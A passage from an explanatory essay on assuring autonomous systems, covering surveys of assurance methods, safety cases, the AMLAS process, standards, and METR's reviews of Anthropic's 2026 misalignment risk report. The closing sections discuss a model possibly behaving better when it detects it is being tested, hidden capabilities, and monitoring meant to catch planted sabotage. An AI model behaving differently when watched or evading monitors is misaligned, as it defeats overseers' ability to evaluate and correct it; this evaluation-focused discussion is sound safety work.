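Interpretable models and visualisation each have their own class. Performance prediction and model-fit tests are both part of self-assessment. Model checking is a formal method, and formal methods come under value alignment, along with methods for learning safely.

This order can help designers plan. A team that wants the delivery robot to run on a readable decision tree has to make that choice early, but it can add a speed display after the robot is finished. Israelsen and Ahmed also expect built-in assurances to have stronger effects, because a display helps only if the user interprets it correctly.

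Israelsen describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues that gives this view some support. A robot searched a town for danger and advised its human partner when to wear protective gear. Its explanations increased trust when its ability was low, but made no significant difference when its ability was high. Good performance seems to have mattered more than the explanations.

The boundaries between the classes are loose, so the number of methods in each depends heavily on who sorts them. The model repair method by Ghosh and colleagues appears under both value alignment and self-assessment. A panel that shows how uncertain sensors affect a mission was classed as performance prediction in 2017 and as visualisation in 2018. Pictures of what neurons respond to come under self-assessment because they help explain a network.

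### Sorting methods by stage of development

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) sort methods by four stages, which may help a developer decide what to do next: managing data, training a model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, they set out the properties its results should have. Training data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

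Their tables list 35 open problems and 62 methods, of which 18 are for data, 13 for training, 19 for verification and 12 for deployment. Some of the 62 entries cover a whole family of methods, others are ordinary good practice, such as documenting a process, and a few appear at more than one stage, so the total isn't a count of distinct techniques.

The methods are also spread unevenly. Of the 19 verification methods, 11 use tests, five use formal proof and three can use either. Only two of the deployment methods deal with updating a model, although Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update. The survey dates from 2019, and tools for verifying neural networks have improved a lot since.

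*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) was written for people who buy autonomous systems, particularly for government. It uses the V-model, a standard diagram that pairs the stages of designing a system with the stages of testing it. It describes five groups of techniques for development, four for acquisition (testing a system before accepting it) and two for sustainment (keeping it working in service). For more on formal methods, it refers readers to a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues on specifying and verifying autonomous robots.

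Ellis and colleagues conclude that most research has gone into development. They base this on the number of references in each part of their paper, which is weak evidence because they chose the references.

The table shows where each family fits in three of these surveys.

| Family | Israelsen and Ahmed | Ashmore and colleagues | Ellis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance prediction | Self-assessment | Deployment, as confidence measures | Development, as uncertainty estimation |
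| Interpretable models | Interpretable models and processes | Training | No separate group |
| Visualisation | Information visualisation | Training, as explanations of a finished model | No separate group |
| Model checking | Value alignment, with other formal methods | Verification | Development or acquisition |

Model checking appears in two places in the last column because engineers can use formal methods either to build a controller that meets its specification or to check an existing one.

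### Scoring more than 200 papers

Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) did a wider search in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*. They looked for work on assurance, validation, verification and testing in many branches of AI, published between 1985 and 2021, and included dissertations and industry papers. They found more than 200 relevant papers that presented methods, and described the literature as a "tangled landscape of conflicting approaches".

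To guide readers through the literature, one survey scored each paper out of ten. A paper earned one point for each feature it had, such as a formal description of its method, a large dataset, a real-world application or a comparison with other methods. Two papers received full marks, one on explainable AI and one on AI in general.

The scores may help someone decide what to read, but they don't show which methods work best. Authors get two of the ten points for declaring success and only one for comparing their method with others, so a paper could score nine without any such comparison.

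Batarseh and colleagues also traced how the field has changed. Expert systems, which reason from rules written by people, dominated until the early 1990s. Researchers later turned to systems that learn from data, and recently to explainable AI. Batarseh and colleagues expect this work to keep growing, but none of their trend lines for 11 branches of AI is statistically significant (*p*-values 0.15 to 0.97).

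### Are there too many methods for a simple answer?

Israelsen and Ahmed say that a complete survey of assurances is "practically impossible". This is partly because they define an assurance broadly, as anything that changes a user's trust. The definition covers a control engineer's stability margins, a classifier's test accuracy and a robot's worn tyres.

Israelsen and Ahmed claim that no single assurance will perform best in every situation. This doesn't follow from the number of methods alone, because if they all did the same job, researchers could test them against one another and recommend the best. Israelsen and Ahmed report that Van Belle and Lisboa reached a similar conclusion about readable models. Israelsen draws the same lesson from Lacave and Díez's review of ways to explain Bayesian networks, which are models built from linked probabilities.

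The surveys mostly base these conclusions on reading papers rather than on comparing methods directly. Kohler and colleagues tested extracted policies and also found that none was best overall. Their tests are stronger evidence, but only for readable models. Choosing between families of methods is hard for several reasons, which these findings don't explain.

A forecast of today's delivery and a proof about the robot's controller serve different purposes, so ranking one above the other makes little sense. Methods within the same family can also suit different purposes. Israelsen and Ahmed note that decision trees and tables are well suited to finding out how a model treats a particular case, but less suited to questions about the whole model, such as whether people with high incomes are more likely to get a loan.

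Raw readings may be enough for trained factory staff, who have similar skills and know what the numbers mean, but may mislead members of the public who have bought a robot for their home. A more detailed display might help the factory staff and make things worse for the home users.

Israelsen lists seven capabilities a system may have, including perception, planning and movement. The 2018 survey concentrates on three things a user has to judge: whether the system is competent, whether it is predictable and whether the situation is normal. Pairing each capability with each judgement gives 21 combinations, and a good assurance for one may be useless for another. For example, evidence that the delivery robot plans well doesn't show that it can see cyclists.

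The best method in theory can be a poor choice for a robot that doesn't meet the method's assumptions. Ellis and colleagues point out that a controller proved safe in one environment may not be safe in another. Ashmore and colleagues add that many proofs about neural networks assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs, which is wrong where a small change in the input ought to change the decision. Li and colleagues' catalogue of assumptions suggests how much an engineer might have to check.

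Researchers judge a failure detector by how well it separates failures from successes, a verification tool by how many problems it settles, and a display by what people do after seeing it. These results have no common scale. Ellis and colleagues suggest judging a whole system by how well it carries out its mission and a learned component by measures specific to machine learning. This is sensible, but it makes evidence about components hard to compare with evidence about systems.

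Ellis and colleagues find no framework for comparing how thorough and effective the techniques are. An engineer with money for only one more method can't look up whether a better failure detector or a better operator display would prevent more accidents.

More research could improve the measures and provide more comparisons. But the other reasons would remain, because operators and certifiers will still need different things, and a proof about a system's planning will not cover its vision.

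### Could benchmarks or standards narrow the choice?

Shared tests can produce a shortlist when several methods do the same job. The 2026 competition described earlier gives a team that needs a tool for verifying neural networks a good idea of where to start. FailBench did something similar for models that judge whether a robot has succeeded. Comparisons are therefore worth making where they are possible, even though there is no simple answer for autonomous systems in general.

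The older literature also offers some support for more general solutions. Batarseh and colleagues found that most early methods for expert systems and neural networks were meant to work across many applications, while more recent ones often deal with one branch of AI in one field, such as stroke prediction. Some of today's variety may therefore reflect how researchers choose their projects, and they could use shared tests to find out which specialised methods work elsewhere. Standards could also help by requiring developers to report results in a common form.

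A shared measure can direct effort towards the wrong thing. Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Researchers proposed an equivalent for neural networks, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Ellis and colleagues report that later work found this measure insufficient. If a standard had required a high score, developers could have met the requirement with tests that were poor at finding faults.

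Ashmore and colleagues also report that, even with a sound measure of coverage, nobody knew how much coverage would be enough or whether one threshold could suit every application. They argue that, for a driverless car, coping with changes in the weather matters more than coping with changes in image contrast. A benchmark that tested only contrast could therefore rank methods accurately and still lead a developer to choose the wrong one.

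A team can also narrow down which assurances to use in its own system. Israelsen suggests letting operators work with a robot and then asking them to rank the features that most affected their trust. If they rank the robot's rusty panels above its confidence display, the team should redesign the display or fix the rust. This would take much less work than testing every possible assurance. But people don't always know what influenced them, so the team should also run trials with and without the display and compare how often operators step in when the robot is about to make a mistake.

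## Combining evidence in an assurance case

After choosing its methods, a team still has to show that the combined results justify putting a robot on the street. An assurance case sets out the main claim, the evidence, the argument linking them, the assumptions behind that argument and any remaining doubts. When the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, the main claim is at the top. Engineers divide it into smaller claims and keep dividing those until evidence can support each one directly. Other symbols mark assumptions and the conditions under which a claim holds.

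### A short case for the delivery robot

Suppose the main claim is that the delivery robot is safe enough to work on 12 named streets, in any weather except snow, with an operator on call. Each of the four families of methods could support a different part of the case:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never starts to cross while its object list includes an approaching car | Model checking of its crossing decisions | The model includes the delay between looking and moving | A car may speed up after the robot sets off |
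| The crossing rule handles every situation on the hazard list | Engineers read the rule as a decision table | The hazard list is complete | Readers can overlook what a rule leaves out |
| The vision system doesn't use shadows to judge that a junction is clear | A saliency map raised the concern; after retraining, removing shadows from 200 scenes hardly ever changed the decision | The edited scenes resemble real ones | The system may rely on some other irrelevant feature |
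| The robot stays at the depot when a trip is likely to fail | Its forecasts matched the results of 1,000 past trips | Future trips will resemble past ones | Few of those trips took place in heavy rain |

None of the four claims establishes that cars in the street get onto the object list. The team could easily miss this gap if it had four good results but no written argument. It needs a fifth claim, such as the limit of one missed car in 100,000 images suggested earlier, and tests to support it.

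### AMLAS, stage by stage

Claims about learned components, like the fifth one, are among the hardest to support. A team at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this part of a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS using a driverless car's stop-sign detector. The figures in this example are illustrative, not experimental results.

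In stage 1, engineers work out how well the detector must perform. They decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then allow for how often the car meets a stop sign, how many video frames show each one, and the car's braking distance. The resulting requirements are that the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

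The second requirement is less strict than it looks, because at 30 frames a second a false-detection rate of 1 per cent means 18 false signs a minute. The car would be safe only if its other software waited for several frames to agree before braking, and if false detections rarely came in long runs. The safety case for the whole car has to cover both conditions.

Stage 2 turns these requirements into measurable targets. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well it locates them. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, and hidden or damaged signs.

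This translation can go wrong. Suppose a detector finds 92 per cent of stop signs, locates them all accurately and never reports a false one. Its score is about 0.92, so it passes, although it misses 8 per cent of signs and the original requirement allowed only 5. Under AMLAS, the translation is therefore a claim that needs its own evidence, such as expert review or simulation.

In stage 3, engineers check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's images come from Germany, so someone has to remove road signs that British roads don't have. The ranges of weather, light and damage from stage 2 give 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every one that can occur. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones. They also set aside verification data for stage 5 and keep them separate from development.

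Developers train the model in stage 4 and record the reason for each decision. In the example, they start from a network already used in a driverless lorry, train many candidates, and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They also have to justify the type of model in the argument, and readability can be part of that justification. The stop-sign detector is an unreadable neural network, but a team building the delivery robot's crossing rule could choose a decision tree partly because people can inspect it.

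Test results and formal verification provide the evidence in stage 5. The verification data deliberately include many hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light, so the resulting score does not estimate how often the detector fails in everyday driving. For fog, Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that represents the amount of fog by a single number. It can prove that no amount below some limit makes the network misclassify any image in the verification set. In their illustration, the detector's score drops below 0.90 when the fog level exceeds 0.5. If normal driving never involves that much fog, engineers can argue that the detector meets the requirement. They also have to argue that the tool's model of fog is realistic enough.

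Stage 6 covers deployment. The car's computer needs a smaller version of the network, which stores its numbers less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer. They also list the assumptions that must stay true in use and plan how to monitor them. They repeat this stage for every update.

Monitoring can also show that the original requirements were incomplete. After hospitals began using a prostate cancer system that had gone through AMLAS, its developers had to reconsider their list of hazards. One hazard they had missed was that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

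Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These applications show that people can use the method, but not that the resulting systems fail less often. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for large language models. They also leave open how to choose precise safety measures and how to justify the requirements on data.

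### When two results share an assumption

Several pieces of evidence for the same claim increase confidence most when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible designs for the delivery robot, 500 are unsafe at junctions. A simulated test passes every safe design but also passes 100 unsafe ones, so a design that passes has an 83 per cent chance (500 in 600) of being safe. Model checking would also pass every safe design and 100 unsafe ones. If the two methods' errors were independent, only 20 unsafe designs would pass both, and a design that passed both would have a 96 per cent chance of being safe.

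But suppose both methods use the same traffic model, which leaves out cyclists, and 75 of the unsafe designs are dangerous only to cyclists. Both methods pass all 75. Each also passes 25 of the other 425 unsafe designs, and if those mistakes are independent, only one or two of these designs pass both. About 76 unsafe designs remain, so a design that passes both methods has an 87 per cent chance of being safe. The second method raises that chance by about 3 points instead of 13.

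A trial on real streets could help more, even if it was less thorough. If it missed one unsafe design in five, whatever the fault, it would pass only 20 of the 100 unsafe designs that passed the simulated test. A design that passed both would then have a 96 per cent chance of being safe.

Shared assumptions can be hard to spot. Two tests may rely on the same labelled images, the same language model to judge success, or engineers who learned the same list of hazards.

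### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, such as a video of the robot crossing in front of a car. Others only weaken the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the simulator had no cyclists.

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may not look hard for defeaters. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

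One remedy is to have a separate team look for flaws in the case. The team might ask whether a car could appear on the delivery robot's object list too late, or whether a wet road could double its stopping distance. The people who wrote the case record each doubt and how they resolved it. They might change the design, collect more evidence, narrow the claim to dry roads, or accept the remaining risk and explain why.

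The search for doubts about an assurance case has no natural end, because someone can always think of another. In their Assurance 2.0 approach to safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when no credible new information seems likely to change the decision. This is a judgement, and a team that has never thought of cyclists, for example, may stop too early.

### Should confidence be a number?

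Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate a single figure for confidence in a whole case. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these methods. They changed details of the examples that the methods' inventors had used and showed that all 12 could give implausible results. They also found little evidence that any method worked in practice, because the inventors had usually offered one plausible example rather than an experiment or a study of past cases.

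Averaging confidence across claims can mislead. Suppose an assurance case has ten equally weighted claims. Engineers are 99 per cent confident in nine of them but only 10 per cent confident in the tenth, which is that the brakes work. The average is about 90 per cent, even though the robot probably can't stop.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism of existing methods but still find a use for probability. In Assurance 2.0, the argument must first be logically sound, meaning the main claim must be true if all the smaller claims are. Evidence counts for more when it would be much less likely if the claim were false. A clean simulation record is therefore poor evidence if the simulator passes nearly every design, including bad ones.

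Once the argument passes these checks, engineers can estimate a lower limit on confidence by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100 per cent. If a case depends on five claims with 2 per cent doubt each, confidence in the main claim is at least 90 per cent, whether or not the doubts are independent. With the same method, the failing brakes would reduce the limit to almost nothing. But 20 claims with 2 per cent doubt each give a limit of only 60 per cent, so a long case can look weak even when each claim is strong.

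Such figures can help a team decide which claim needs more evidence. They are a poor basis for approving a system, because the doubts are mostly expert guesses and the total leaves out any assumption nobody noticed.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for conventional software. DO-178C, the usual standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including thorough testing of the conditions in the code. Such testing reveals little about a neural network, whose code mostly performs the same multiplications and additions for every input.

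Regulators have not finished adapting these rules to machine learning. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe concept papers and roadmaps from European and American aviation regulators, and a process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE that was still in development. They find the same five expectations in aviation, space and nuclear power:

- A validated reference, such as a tested physical model, decides what is safe.
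- An independent check covers every action with serious consequences.
- The system deals explicitly with uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.
- A person can override it.
- Developers document its whole life.

Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company whose product follows this pattern, so they have an interest in finding it. They also acknowledge that the documents differ in status and don't form a single certification regime.

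For road vehicles, ISO 26262 comes closest to prescribing methods. It recommends particular techniques for each level of risk, though developers can justify alternatives. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists what the case should cover, but lets developers choose their design and test methods.

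These standards are not laws in themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for driverless cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, but does not specify how to prove that they do. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 requires suppliers to provide a safety case and largely lets them choose the methods. AMLAS has also informed Dstl's guidance. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, an American national-security memorandum from June 2026 requires AI in service to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing and verification.

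Leaving the choice of methods to developers makes sense while the methods are changing quickly. But it means regulators need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about general-purpose models, which have no fixed task or operating area. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes one about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

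The argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, deliberately harmful training processes, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the harm.

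Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

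The reviewers' reason matters because limited capability is a temporary defence. A more capable model could make the conclusion false even if Anthropic's safeguards and training stayed the same, and the reviewers doubted that the report's methods would detect the change.

Tests of a model's behaviour also share the assumption that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. In its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about this assumption. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, ten tests that it detects may provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its August report.

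Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had extensive private data for its November review of a different section. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

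Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. It also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The critical findings in October are some evidence that these ties did not decide the outcome. But as long as a company can veto reviews, the public can't know whether the published ones are typical.

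Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

The stop-sign example shows that precise claims are easier to test. Anyone with enough labelled video could test the claim that a detector finds at least 95 per cent of signs within 80 metres, but it is unclear what observation would refute "very unlikely". A company could make part of its argument testable by claiming, for example, that its monitoring catches at least 90 per cent of the sabotage attempts that an outside team secretly plants.
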